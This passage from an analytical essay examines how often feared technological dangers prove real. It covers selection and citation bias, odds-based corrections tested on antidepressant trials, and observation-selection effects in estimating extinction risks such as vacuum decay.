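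Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with ignored warnings, and that fear of them is no reason to avoid precaution. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they did not count ignored warnings by the same method and did not know how many precautions governments had taken in total. Their 88 cases came from authors who were arguing that regulation is excessive, so the cases were selected on an alleged outcome. The study was an audit of those authors' claims, and its result on that narrower question is striking.

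### The critics' lists and the dispute over them

Many of the 88 cases came from two sources. One was a 1995 book in which the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky checked well-known environmental and health scares against the research and thought most of them baseless. The other was the American Council on Science and Health list described above, by Adam Lieberman and Simona Kwon. Hansen and Tickner credit seven cases at least partly to Wildavsky and accept none of them as needless regulation. They accept two, saccharin and food irradiation, of the 28 they credit at least partly to Lieberman and Kwon.

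Part of this gap arises because the two sides define a needless fear differently. The American Council on Science and Health includes cases in which "a very small risk was exaggerated", as well as cases with no risk. Hansen and Tickner require evidence that the suspected risk was absent. On acid rain, Wildavsky could cite federal research to say that the damage was far smaller than the headlines suggested, while Hansen and Tickner could cite the same research to say that the damage was real.

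The burden of proof matters just as much. The cranberry scare began in 1959, when the American government warned that some of the crop might contain a weedkiller that caused cancer in rats. Wildavsky, Lieberman and Kwon, and Mazur all treat it as a false alarm, but Hansen and Tickner leave it undecided. They also leave electromagnetic fields undecided, although Mazur's publisher gives leukaemia from power lines as an example of a fear that research does not support. Many fears count as false alarms if it is enough that years of research have failed to confirm them, but very few do if panels of experts must be confident that no harm exists, since experts seldom say that. The International Agency for Research on Cancer placed only one substance in its category for those that probably do not cause cancer in humans.

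Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently. Some of their entries are open to challenge. For example, they list monosodium glutamate, a flavour enhancer, as a real risk, though American food regulators consider it generally safe.

Each side also suspects the other's motives. The American Council on Science and Health says that activists, journalists and regulators have manipulated the public. Hansen and Tickner suggest that industry deliberately spreads claims of over-regulation, and cite leaked documents that show companies recruiting scientists to cast doubt on risks. Either charge may be true, but neither helps decide whether a particular fear was sound. The audit gives good reason to check every entry in a published list of scares before using it as a list of false alarms. Checking takes less work than it seems, because the two sides often agree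 on the facts of a case and disagree about how to label it.

### Telling a false alarm from an averted harm

When a predicted harm does not occur, it can mean that the danger was never there or that people prevented it. Hansen and Tickner's categories do not distinguish between the two. They describe their 28 real risks as cases in which a lack of regulation could have led to harm, and in some cases did. The group therefore mixes harms that occurred with harms that regulation prevented or reduced. One of the 28 is ozone depletion. Governments agreed to phase out CFCs from 1987, and someone who noticed only that the predicted wave of skin cancers had not arrived might think the warning was a false alarm.

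The way to tell is to look for people who faced the same danger without the precaution.

| Entry | Evidence that supports it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | No harm occurred even where people took no precautions, or direct tests found no danger | Swine flu in 1976 |
| Averted harm | Harm occurred where people took no precautions, or research shows that it would have | Thalidomide in the United States |
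| Undecided case | Nobody has made a convincing comparison or test | Nitrites in meat, as a cause of cancer |

The swine flu vaccine cannot be the reason there was no epidemic, because about 160 million Americans and almost everyone abroad never had it. With thalidomide, the experience of other countries shows that caution did prevent harm. Frances Kelsey, an official at the American drug regulator, refused to approve the drug in 1960, and few American babies were harmed, while thousands were born with damaged limbs in countries that had allowed it. Without those countries for comparison, her refusal might appear on lists of needless regulation today.

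Nitrites are harder to classify. Americans now eat far less of them, but it would take a careful comparison to show how many cancers this prevented, if any. The warning should be listed as undecided, even though the precaution was sensible and cheap. Many technologies have the same problem because every country adopted the precaution at about the same time, leaving no country without it for comparison.

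Corn leaf blight fits none of the three entries well. Hansen and Tickner report that the blight returned in 1971 but did much less damage, probably because the weather was different. The danger was real and luck prevented the harm, so it would be a mistake to count the blight as a false alarm when estimating how often feared dangers prove real. The same reasoning raises a doubt about swine flu, since nobody can be certain that the virus would have failed to spread if the same winter were repeated. But two studies from 1976, one of volunteers in England and one of monkeys, had suggested that it caused only mild illness.

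These entries describe the danger and leave open whether the decision was a good one. Hansen and Tickner argue that even with hindsight, Ford was not obviously wrong to order the vaccine, given what scientists knew and how many people might have died.

### A random sample of 100 risks

Hansen and Tickner started from a list of accusations and Mazur from a list of news stories. For *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2005), Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues built a list from scratch and sampled it at random to find out whether Europe or the United States takes more precautions. The political scientist David Vogel had argued that the United States was stricter until the 1980s and Europe then overtook it. Other writers had reached different conclusions, usually from a few prominent cases or a single industry.

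Hammitt and colleagues searched for every study since 1970 that ranked risks or asked people about them, and followed up the sources those studies cited. They found 403 lists in 252 sources, with 11,992 entries. They removed entries that were for other regions or too vague to study, such as "lifestyle", and merged duplicates, which left 2,878 distinct risks. This took a full-time researcher and six part-time assistants about a year. They then drew 100 risks at random, which takes minutes with a computer or a table of random numbers, whereas scholars usually choose risks by judgement.

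Two of the researchers spent another year comparing European and American rules for each risk in every year from 1970 to 2004. They gave +1 if Europe's rules were stricter, −1 if America's were, and 0 if the two were equal or impossible to compare. They scored independently, settled their differences by discussion, and gave less weight to scores they were unsure of.

Over the whole period the average was 0.04 with the weights and −0.02 without them. Neither figure differs reliably from zero. After about 1990 there was a slight shift towards Europe, of less than a tenth of a point by 2004. The individual risks behaved in many ways:

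- For 33 risks, the two sides scored as equal throughout, although for 12 of these the researchers had found no information about rules on either side.
- For 20 risks, one side was stricter all along, Europe in 11 cases and America in nine.
- For 35 risks, the balance moved once, towards Europe in 21 cases and towards America in 14.
- The other 12 went back and forth or followed some more complicated path.

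Vogel's pattern, in which America starts out stricter and Europe ends up stricter, appeared in only five of the 100. He argued his case more fully in a 2012 book, using cases in four detailed chapters. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013), in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, replied that scholars who study only the most visible risks will predictably misdescribe the rest, and that readers accept the result because it matches what they already believe. One reviewer had conceded that Wiener and colleagues had better evidence but was still inclined to side with Vogel. According to Wiener and colleagues, both sides agree that they reached different conclusions mainly because they chose cases differently.

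Vogel's famous cases may still be useful, because Hammitt and colleagues counted every risk equally, whether it was a dangerous chemical or a minor sporting hazard. If Europe were stricter about the few largest risks and America about many small ones, their average would not show the difference. Someone who cares mainly about large risks might do better to choose cases at random from among those.

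The list was also not a random sample of all risks, since it came mostly from English-language academic work on risk perception and had more than four times as many entries for the United States alone as for Europe alone. Scoring doubtful cases as ties also pushed the results towards no difference. The two scorers disagreed by about 0.1 on average, more than the shift they were trying to measure, although both found the same small shift after 1990.

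For arguments about technology and danger, the study is mainly useful for showing that researchers can turn a vague set of cases into a list, sample it, and find that a persuasive story built on well-known examples fits one case in twenty. But Hammitt and colleagues sampled risks and compared regulations without checking whether each fear had proved sound, so their result can't be used to estimate how often such fears were false alarms.

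### What the makers believed

None of these researchers asked how often company heads are right when they warn that their own product may be catastrophic. Mazur recorded whether an alarm came from scientists, officials or campaigners, but the published findings do not separate out warnings from the people who made the technology. A warning would count the same whether the maker shared the public alarm, rejected it or had never considered the danger. Hansen and Tickner recorded whether regulators suspected a risk, and Hammitt and colleagues recorded only what the rules required.

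The swine flu case is very different from that of AI developers. The experts whom Ford consulted voted unanimously for the vaccine and sincerely feared the virus, but they had not made the virus. The harm came from the vaccine, which drug companies made and many of the experts had thought safe. The experts can fairly be counted as people who believed in a danger and were wrong, but not as makers who feared their own product and carried on.

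A researcher could add the missing information by searching for dated evidence of what the makers thought in Mazur's 31 warnings and Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases. The search would go faster for products that ended in lawsuits, but a lack of records wouldn't prove that nobody worried. For now, Mazur's figure of 18 out of 31 covers alarms that reached the public. The figure for makers' own fears could be higher, because makers know their products best, or lower, because they may overrate their products' power.

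## Correcting a skewed set of cases, with numbers

Searching for forgotten cases is slow, and most people who argue from history have only a short list of famous ones. They can still correct that list if they can estimate how many times as likely writers are to cite a case that ended in harm as one that did not. The correction uses odds instead of percentages. The odds of harm are the number of cases that ended in harm divided by the number that did not, so a share of 20% means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25.

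The true odds of harm equal the odds among cited cases, multiplied by the citation rate of harmless cases and divided by the citation rate of harmful ones.

To see why, let H be the number of harmful cases in the population and N the number of harmless ones. Let a be the citation rate of the harmful cases and b that of the harmless ones. Writers will then cite about a × H harmful cases and b × N harmless ones, so the odds among cited cases, C, are (a × H) / (b × N). Multiplying by b/a leaves H/N, which is the true odds, O:

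O = C × b / a

The true share is O / (1 + O).

### An invented example, run in both directions

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 historical cases ended in harm, and that writers cite 50% of the harmful cases and 5% of the harmless ones. A reader will find 10 harmful cases and 4 harmless ones, and will conclude that 71% ended in harm. To correct for this, the reader can multiply the odds of harm among the cited cases, 10/4 or 2.5, by the ratio of the citation rates, 0.05/0.50. This gives odds of 0.25, or a share of 20%, which is the true figure.

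Now suppose another writer collects needless panics from the same 100 cases, citing 50% of the harmless cases and 5% of the harmful ones. The collection will contain 40 harmless cases and one harmful one, so harm seems to occur about 2% of the time. The odds of harm are 1/40, or 0.025. Multiplying by 0.50 and dividing by 0.05 gives 0.25 again. Readers of the two collections could disagree about whether harm is common even though both had counted correctly.

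Harmful cases are ten times as likely to appear in the first collection, so the correction divides the odds of harm by ten. It is easy to divide the percentage by mistake, which turns 71% into 7%, about a third of the true figure.

The formula also needs at least one case of each kind. Lists selected on the outcome, such as the ten notorious industries described earlier, contain only one kind, so one of the citation rates is zero and the formula requires dividing zero by zero. The only remedy is to find cases of the missing kind.

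Statisticians have used this correction for decades. King and Zeng's *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (2001) explains it for political scientists who study war. Their data has 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries since the Second World War, and the pair was at war in only 1,042 of them. A researcher can avoid almost all the work of data collection by collecting every war and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, then correcting for the surplus of wars. King and Zeng write the correction with logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction. In the invented example, the logarithm of 2.5 is 0.92 and the logarithm of the tenfold advantage is 2.30, so the difference is −1.39, the logarithm of 0.25.

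A researcher who deliberately oversamples wars knows by how much, because complete lists of wars exist. But nobody has chosen or measured the rates at which famous technologies are cited.

### How much the ratio matters

Only the ratio of the two citation rates affects the result. Rates of 50% and 5% lead to the same correction as rates of 10% and 1%, although the lower rates leave fewer cited cases. This helps because a researcher may be able to estimate the ratio without knowing either rate.

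The table takes an invented list in which 9 out of 10 cited cases ended in harm.

| How many times as likely writers are to cite harm | True odds of harm | True share that ended in harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equally likely) | 9 | 90% |
| 3 | 3 | 75% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 47% |
| 30 | 0.3 | 23% |

Researchers have measured ratios this large in scientific publishing. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, compared experiments in economics and psychology with later repeats by other scientists. If journals published everything, a strong result followed by a weak repeat would be just as common as a weak result followed by a strong repeat, so any imbalance shows how much journals and authors prefer strong results. They found that results that were statistically significant by the usual test were over 30 times as likely to be published as results that were not.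 In research on whether minimum wages reduce employment, studies that found a significant reduction were about three times as likely to be published as studies that found no significant effect.

In a third field, the treatment of children for worms, the preference seemed to be reversed. Studies that found no significant effect on weight were more likely to appear in a review, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no preference. These ratios describe what scientists publish, so they shouldn't be used as citation rates for historical disasters. But they show that a ratio of 30 is not absurd, and that the direction of a skew needs checking too.

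### Testing the correction on a complete list

Drug trials offer a good test of the formula. Companies seeking approval in the United States must register their trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so its files include the trials that never reached a journal. We can't test the formula this way on a case like leaded gasoline, because nobody can rerun its history to see which version writers would remember.

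De Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018), in *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments*, compiled 105 antidepressant trials from these files. The FDA considered 53 positive, meaning that the drug worked, and 52 negative or questionable. Companies and researchers published 52 of the positive trials (98%) and 25 of the others (48%). Someone who read only the journals would find that 52 of 77 trials, or 68%, were positive, which is odds of 2.08. The formula corrects these odds to 1.02, or a share of 50%, which matches the FDA's files.

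That success was guaranteed, because the publication rates came from the same 105 trials. A harder test is to measure the rates on one set of trials and apply them to another. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review article, reports that among 74 trials of older antidepressants, 37 of the 38 positive trials were published, compared with 14 of the other 36. Positive trials were therefore 2.5 times as likely to be published. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. All 15 positive trials were published, as were nine of the other 15, so 62.5% of the published trials were positive. Correcting this figure with the older ratio of 2.5 gives 40%, but the true share across all 30 trials was 50%.

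The correction overshot because companies had become more open. For the newer drugs, positive trials were only 1.7 times as likely to be published. Turner and colleagues think that public trial registers and new disclosure rules played a major part, though lawsuits and bad publicity may also have helped. A citation ratio calculated from 1950s products may likewise be wrong for products of the 2000s.

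The antidepressant trials also show how successive filters can add up. Half of the 105 trials were positive, as were 68% of the published ones. Ten negative trials became positive in print because their authors left out unfavourable results or promoted a secondary measure to the main one. That raised the share of published trials that looked positive to 81% (62 of 77). Other researchers cited positive trials about three times as often, 92 times each against 32. Roughly nine in ten citations would therefore have been to trials that looked positive.

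An old case also has to pass several filters before a reader hears of it, such as whether its documents survive and whether a later author chooses it as an example. If two of these filters each make harmful cases three times as likely to get through as other cases, harmful cases are nine times as likely to be cited. The ten relabelled trials are a different problem, because the formula assumes that every cited case is labelled correctly.

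### Conduct can be distorted too

The makers' conduct also affects which cases people remember. Suppose that 20% of 1,000 cases ended in harm and that the makers concealed something in 30% of cases, both where harm occurred and where it didn't. The table shows the chance of being remembered for each combination of harm and concealment. All the numbers are invented.

| Kind of case | Cases | Chance of being remembered | Remembered cases |
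|---|---|---|---|
| Harm and concealment | 60 | 90% | 54 |
| Harm only | 140 | 30% | 42 |
| Concealment only | 240 | 10% | 24 |
| Neither | 560 | 2% | 11 |

Companies concealed something in 54 of the 96 cases of harm that people remember, or 56%. Among all cases of harm, the share is 30%. A writer who knew that about 30% of all companies conceal things would conclude from the 56% that concealment leads to harm, though the two are unrelated here. Repressing unions similarly seemed to cause economic growth until Geddes included slow-growing countries.

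Comparing remembered harms with remembered harmless cases does not fix this. The makers concealed something in 24 of the 35 harmless cases people remember (69%). A writer who made this comparison would wrongly conclude that concealment protects the public, because hardly anyone remembers an open company whose product did no harm.

If memory depended only on whether harm occurred, concealment would appear in 30% of the remembered harms and 30% of the remembered harmless cases, and comparing the two groups would be sound. Medical researchers rely on this when they compare patients who have a disease with people who don't. King and Zeng warn that the comparison fails if something other than the outcome affects who gets into one of the groups. Their example is a study comparing all the liver cancer patients in a local hospital with a random sample of healthy Americans. The patients sought care,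 found the right specialist and had the right tests, so they will differ from the random sample in ways that have nothing to do with cancer.

King and Zeng suggest taking the healthy group from people who had the same test and turned out not to have the disease. For companies, that would mean comparing those whose files a court opened over a real harm with those, such as Dow Corning, whose files were opened over a false alarm. The result would hold only for companies that people sue.

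Another remedy is to apply the formula separately to each kind of conduct. In the invented table, harmful cases are nine times as likely to be remembered as harmless ones where the company concealed something (90% against 10%), and 15 times as likely where it did not (30% against 2%). Using each group's own ratio gives the correct harm rate of 20% for both. Using a single average ratio of about 11 creates a false difference between them, with 17% harm where there was concealment and 26% where there was not.

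### Small numbers and disputed labels

Even an unskewed list of cases may be too short to give a precise estimate. In Mazur's study of old health warnings, 18 out of 31, or 58%, proved valid. If those 31 were a random sample from a much larger number of warnings, the 95% confidence interval for the share of valid warnings in the larger group would run from about 41% to 74%, using Wilson's method, which suits small samples. Most warnings in the larger group could therefore have been false, or nearly three quarters could have been true.

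The 31 warnings were not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is greater. The true share of valid warnings would be 32% if valid warnings were three times as likely as false ones to get onto the list, and 81% if false ones were three times as likely.

The labels can change the share of valid warnings just as easily. Each of Mazur's warnings counts for about three percentage points, so if later research overturned three of the 18 valid ones, the share would drop to 48%. Excluding the disputed cranberry scare, one of his false alarms, would instead raise it to 60%.

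When many cases are undecided, a researcher who drops them without saying so can hide most of the uncertainty. In Hansen and Tickner's list of 88 cases of alleged over-regulation, 28 were real risks, four were needless regulation and 32 were undecided. The other 24 fall outside these three categories. Of the 32 decided cases, 88% were real risks. Counting the undecided cases as well, the share would be 44% if they all proved groundless and 94% if they all proved real. None of these percentages is a base rate.

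Whether to count averted harms depends on whether the question is how often the danger was real or how often harm occurred. In a hypothetical set of 20 warnings, eight ended in harm, four were averted harms and eight were false alarms. The danger was real in 12 cases, or 60%, but harm occurred in only eight, or 40%. A writer who says the danger was real in 40% of cases has counted four successful precautions as false alarms.

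The choice also affects the correction, because writers may cite averted harms as rarely as false alarms. If they do, it is safer to divide the number of cited cases of each kind by that kind's citation rate. Suppose a list contains ten harms, one averted harm and four false alarms, with citation rates of 50%, 5% and 5%. These invented figures imply 20 harms, 20 averted harms and 80 false alarms in the population, so the danger was real in 40 of 120 cases, or 33%. Counting the averted harm as a harm, with a citation rate of 50%, gives only 22%. The separate correction depends heavily on one case and on whether its label is correct, because the single averted harm represents 20 in the population.

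### What to report when the citation rates are unknown

King and Zeng's *Estimating risk and rate levels, ratios and differences in case-control studies* (2002) deals with a similar gap in medical studies. Researchers often know how common smoking is among heart patients and among healthy people, but not what share of the whole population has heart disease. Methods at the time required them to assume that this share was practically zero, that they knew it exactly, or that they knew nothing about it. King and Zeng advised them to state a range they were willing to defend and calculate the answer at both ends.

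In their example, 60% of heart patients and 49% of healthy people smoke. A researcher who doesn't know how common heart disease is can infer nothing from these figures about a smoker's chance of having it. If between 5% and 15% of the population has the disease, a smoker's chance is between 6% and 18%, and a non-smoker's is between 4% and 12%. The ratio of the two chances falls in a much narrower range, with smokers between 1.46 and 1.53 times as likely as non-smokers to have the disease.

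King and Zeng also note that a larger sample doesn't help, because the data contain no information about how common the outcome is. Citing 50 famous disasters instead of ten doesn't show how many harmless cases writers have passed over. Spreading guesses evenly from 0% to 100% isn't neutral either, because anyone who does so is assuming an average of 50%.

A researcher can get a defensible range for the citation ratio from a small but complete source, such as the minutes of one scientific academy over 20 years. Suppose the minutes record ten warnings that came true and 40 false alarms, and that popular books mention five of the true warnings and two of the false alarms. The citation rates are then 50% and 5%, a ratio of ten. These invented numbers are about as large as one researcher could hope for, yet the ratio is shaky. It would fall to about seven if the books mentioned one more false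 alarm and rise to 20 if they mentioned one fewer.

The researcher should also report the ratio at which the conclusion would change. This ratio is the odds among cited cases divided by the odds at which the reader would change their mind. A share of 50% means odds of 1, and a share of 10% means odds of 1/9.

| Cited cases that ended in harm or proved valid | True share falls below 50% if such cases are more than | True share falls below 10% if such cases are more than |
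|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 (invented) | 9 times as likely to be cited | 81 times as likely |
| 10 of 14 (invented) | 2.5 times as likely | 22.5 times as likely |
| 18 of 31 (Mazur) | 1.4 times as likely | 12.5 times as likely |

Mazur's figures would therefore stop supporting the claim that most such dangers prove real if valid warnings were even slightly more likely than false ones to get onto the list. They would still support the claim that at least one in ten proves real, even if the skew were much larger. That weaker claim may be enough for someone deciding whether to worry about a catastrophe.

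These thresholds ignore chance, which matters a lot with only ten cases. The 95% range for 9 out of 10 runs from about 60% to 98%. After correction for a tenfold citation ratio, it runs from 13% to 85%, so reporting only the single figure of 47% would be misleading. If the uncorrected share is 60% rather than 90%, the true share falls below 10% once cases of harm are about 13 times as likely to be cited as other cases, compared with 81 times for 90%.

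For the invented list of ten, a careful writer could report that nine cases ended in harm and that such cases are probably between 3 and 30 times as likely to be cited as the others, giving the reasons for that range. The true share of cases ending in harm would then be between 23% and 75%, before allowing for chance, and would exceed half only if the ratio were below nine. A reader who thinks the ratio is 5 and another who thinks it is 20 will still disagree about whether most such dangers prove real, but they will know that they disagree because of the ratio.

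## Catastrophes that would leave nobody to record them

The correction for citation rates works only if a list contains at least one fear that came true and one that didn't. A list of feared human extinctions can contain only survivals, because nobody would be alive to cite an extinction. It might include the particle colliders, the atomic bomb that did not ignite the atmosphere, and the Moon samples, if the feared plague would have killed everybody. Searching the archives for forgotten cases can't correct such a list, because it can only add more false alarms.

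A list of feared extinctions would look the same whether the risk in each case had been one in a billion or one in three, because an extinction would have left nobody to record it. This observation selection effect makes dangerous work look safer than it was. The habit of citing remembered harms has the opposite effect, but the two skews don't cancel out, because they act on different cases. Suppose a list has six harms and four false alarms, none of them about extinction, so that 60% ended in harm. Adding five feared extinctions lowers the share to 40%. That drop was predictable without looking up the five cases, since none of them could have ended in extinction and still been on the list.

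### How large the skew could be

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) tried to measure the effect for natural disasters such as giant volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts. They treat it as a form of sampling bias, because geologists can find only those past disasters that did not prevent humans from existing.

The simplest model assumes a 50% chance (P) that a disaster, such as a volcanic eruption, happens in a given period, and a 10% chance (Q) that humanity survives if it does. Imagine 1,000 planets like the Earth. The disaster happens on 500 of them, and people survive it on 50. Together with the 500 planets that had no disaster, that makes 550 inhabited planets, of which only 50, or one in 11, have a disaster in their past. The true chance was one in two, 5.5 times as high.

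The table shows how the gap depends on Q, with P still at 50%.

| Chance that humanity survives the disaster | Inhabited planets with the disaster in their past | True chance divided by that share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 47% | 1.06 |
| 50% | 33% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 9% | 5.5 |
| 1% | 1% | about 50 |
| 0% | 0% | no limit |

For events that would certainly wipe out humanity, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people "should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They point out that geologists could never find a crater left by a 100-kilometre asteroid in the last million years, however often such asteroids strike planets like Earth.

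### Why survival is still evidence

Suppose somebody must take a gamble that has either a 50% or a 10% chance of killing them, and they think the two are equally likely. If they survive, they should raise the probability that it was the safer gamble to 64%, and if they survive the same gamble ten times, to 99.7%. Their survival is evidence about the risk even though they could never have observed their own death.

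The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that this holds for whole species too. He accepts that survivors should expect to find unusually few disasters in their past, but he thinks Ćirković and colleagues overlook that long survival is itself evidence that such disasters are rare. In his analysis the two effects cancel, so a long record is a fair guide to the true rate.

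In an invented example, geologists find one eruption in 11 periods and know that humanity had a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. They want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is one in 11, the rate in the record, or one in two.

| Evidence | Probability if the chance is 1 in 2 | Probability if the chance is 1 in 11 | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People survived all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1 in 11, by about 280 to 1 |
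| Exactly one eruption happened, given that people survived | 39% | 10% | 1 in 2, by about 4 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.05% | 3.9% | 1 in 11, by about 72 to 1 |

The first row outweighs the second, which is the skew that Ćirković and colleagues describe. The second row alone would suggest that the record badly understates the danger.

A comment under *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post on an online forum, reaches the same conclusion by tracing causes. The size of the risk affects whether people exist today only by affecting whether the catastrophe happens. Once people know whether it happened, they learn nothing more about the risk from the fact that they exist.

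### Where the two sides part

Both sides accept the arithmetic of the 1,000 planets but disagree about whether people may count their own survival as evidence. Ćirković and colleagues treat survival as something any observer was bound to find, whatever the risk. Thomas replies that beliefs should depend on the evidence people have, whether or not they could have had different evidence.

Thomas illustrates this with a fishing net that has six-inch holes. Someone who catches only large fish with it learns almost nothing about small fish. But if its maker designed it to catch every fish in that pond, the wide holes are evidence that the pond has no small fish. He thinks survival is like the net designed for its pond, because how long a species lasts depends on how dangerous its surroundings are.

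He also imagines Jill, a Martian who has studied the Earth's history. Her existence never depended on the Earth escaping disaster, so she can clearly treat its long survival as evidence of low risk. Jack, on Earth, knows the same facts, except that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Thomas sees no reason why this difference should change anyone's estimate of how often volcanoes erupt.

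Thomas's argument relies on a disputable assumption that someone who knows an eruption has a one in two chance should be 50% confident that it will happen, even though the eruption affects how many people will ever live. Some theories instead start from a person who doesn't know which of all the people in the world they are. Learning who they are counts in favour of worlds with few people, which can pull their confidence away from the known chance. Thomas thinks ordinary reasoning about chances should not depend on such a strange starting point, but he expects others to disagree.

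Thomas seems to have the better argument, since his opponents need to explain why Jack should be more worried than Jill when they have the same information. But *A Pin and a Balloon*, a later defence of the older view, puts the effect at a factor of 10 to 100 in most plausible cases. It adds that a catastrophe may be long overdue and that a small human action could set it off.

The dispute matters less for short lists. Even if survival counts fully as evidence, five famous fears that didn't come true are too few to show that such fears are nearly always groundless. If each of five gambles had a 10% chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving all five would be 59%. It would take about 300 survivals in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that the average risk was below 1%.

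A long record of survival can be more informative. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) concluded from humans' 200,000 years of existence that the chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below one in 14,000 per year. They then asked whether an observation selection effect could have biased this estimate, since nobody could do the calculation until people had developed science. The estimate hardly changed if science could have arisen early by luck, because in a very dangerous world the few species that survived long enough to develop science would mostly have done so quickly, and so would have short histories. The record would be uninformative only if science always needed a fixed time of nearly 200,000 years. They thought this implausible because some African communities had art and advanced tools more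 than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe.

Thomas would rely on the record even in that case. But both he and they are writing about dangers that have existed throughout human history. Humanity's two hundred thousand years of survival are no evidence about a danger people created last year.

### Evidence that does not depend on survival

#### Near misses and smaller harms

Many dangers that could end humanity also occur in smaller forms that leave survivors and records. Ćirković and colleagues suggest estimating the rate of huge impacts from smaller craters and checking that estimate against craters on other bodies in the solar system. Astronomers can likewise count exploding stars in other galaxies. If a calculation of catastrophic risk also predicts how often smaller accidents of the same kind should happen, researchers can test it by comparing that prediction with the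 record.

Near misses need as much checking as any other case. Ćirković and colleagues describe the eruption of Toba in Sumatra, 74,000 years ago, as perhaps the one time humanity almost died out, because it may have left only about 1,000 people alive. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that this is controversial. Communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and most species of great ape show no collapse in numbers at that time.

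"An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction" treats the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 as a near miss of a newer, human-caused kind. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk that year was more than four times the paper's upper limit for the annual risk from all natural causes combined. Both inputs are guesses, but neither is subject to the observation selection effect.

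#### The age of the Earth

Some dangers could not occur on a smaller scale. A speculative example is vacuum decay, in which empty space would drop into a state of lower energy. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. To study this and other cosmic dangers, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, looked for evidence that did not depend on the Earth having survived so far.

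To assess the risk from black holes and strangelets, researchers looked at objects whose destruction would not have killed anyone on Earth. No other planet in the solar system has collapsed into a black hole or strange matter in 4.6 billion years, and astronomers see many stars that are about 10 billion years old.

That method fails for vacuum decay, because nobody could see it coming. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Many habitable planets formed much earlier. If vacuum decay were common, it would have destroyed most regions of space before late planets could form there, and nearly all intelligent species would live on early planets. The Earth's late formation is therefore evidence that vacuum decay is rare. They calculated that it strikes any one place less than once every 1.1 billion years on average, with 99.9% confidence,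 or less than once every 2.5 billion years, with 95% confidence.

Adrian Kent, who had criticised the collider reviews, objected to the first published version. In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* (2005), he pointed out that the date is evidence only about catastrophes that would both destroy existing planets and stop new ones from forming. Vacuum decay would do both, but an asteroid can only hit a planet that already exists. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom use the date only for vacuum decay and thank Kent for spotting loopholes.

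Thomas thinks the correction was unnecessary. He counts survival itself as evidence and gets a limit of once in 4.5 billion years, also at 95% confidence. The two limits differ by less than a factor of two, even though this example seemed to need the correction most.

#### Physical arguments

When scientists understand how a disaster would have to happen, they can judge the danger without any historical record. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work on the atomic bomb, later called ignition of the atmosphere "simply impossible", according to AI Impacts. The case for safety depends on whether his physics was right, and if it was, the survival of the atmosphere adds nothing to that case.

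### When the safety argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, a paper that a journal published in 2010, observe that an expert who calculates the chance of a disaster is really giving the chance if the argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader finds the argument solid and gives it only a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. If it is flawed, the reader puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand. The chance that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens is then about one in a billion, and the chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million,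 a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake.

A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is a fair assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Experts also make serious mistakes when they know that lives are at stake. In 1954 American weapons designers predicted that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would release the energy of four to eight million tons of TNT. It released the energy of 15 million tons because they had left out the reactions of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

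Ord and colleagues apply the formula mainly to the Large Hadron Collider. Their example of a flawed safety case is the one for the older collider at Brookhaven, which had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom argued that the case ignored the observation selection effect. If Thomas is right, Tegmark and Bostrom's criticism was mistaken. Either way, competent people published a faulty argument about the end of the world, which supports Ord and colleagues' general point.

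As they acknowledge, the formula depends on how likely the catastrophe would be if the argument were flawed, which nobody knows. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, and a reader who puts the probability of catastrophe in that case at one in a billion will arrive back at the report's original estimate. A small chance of error is therefore a good reason to have the argument checked, but it doesn't establish a particular level of risk.

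Critics also worry that the reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is harmless. Ord and colleagues answer that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, so it seems just as likely to do so as not dropping it. They accept that their own argument may also be wrong, but even a reader who gives it only a 10% chance of being right should raise the estimated risk from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

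If a second argument for safety also has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, independently of the first, both will be flawed only one time in a million. With the other numbers unchanged, the total risk falls to about two in a billion. Two arguments that rely on the same theory are not independent, however, and can fail together.

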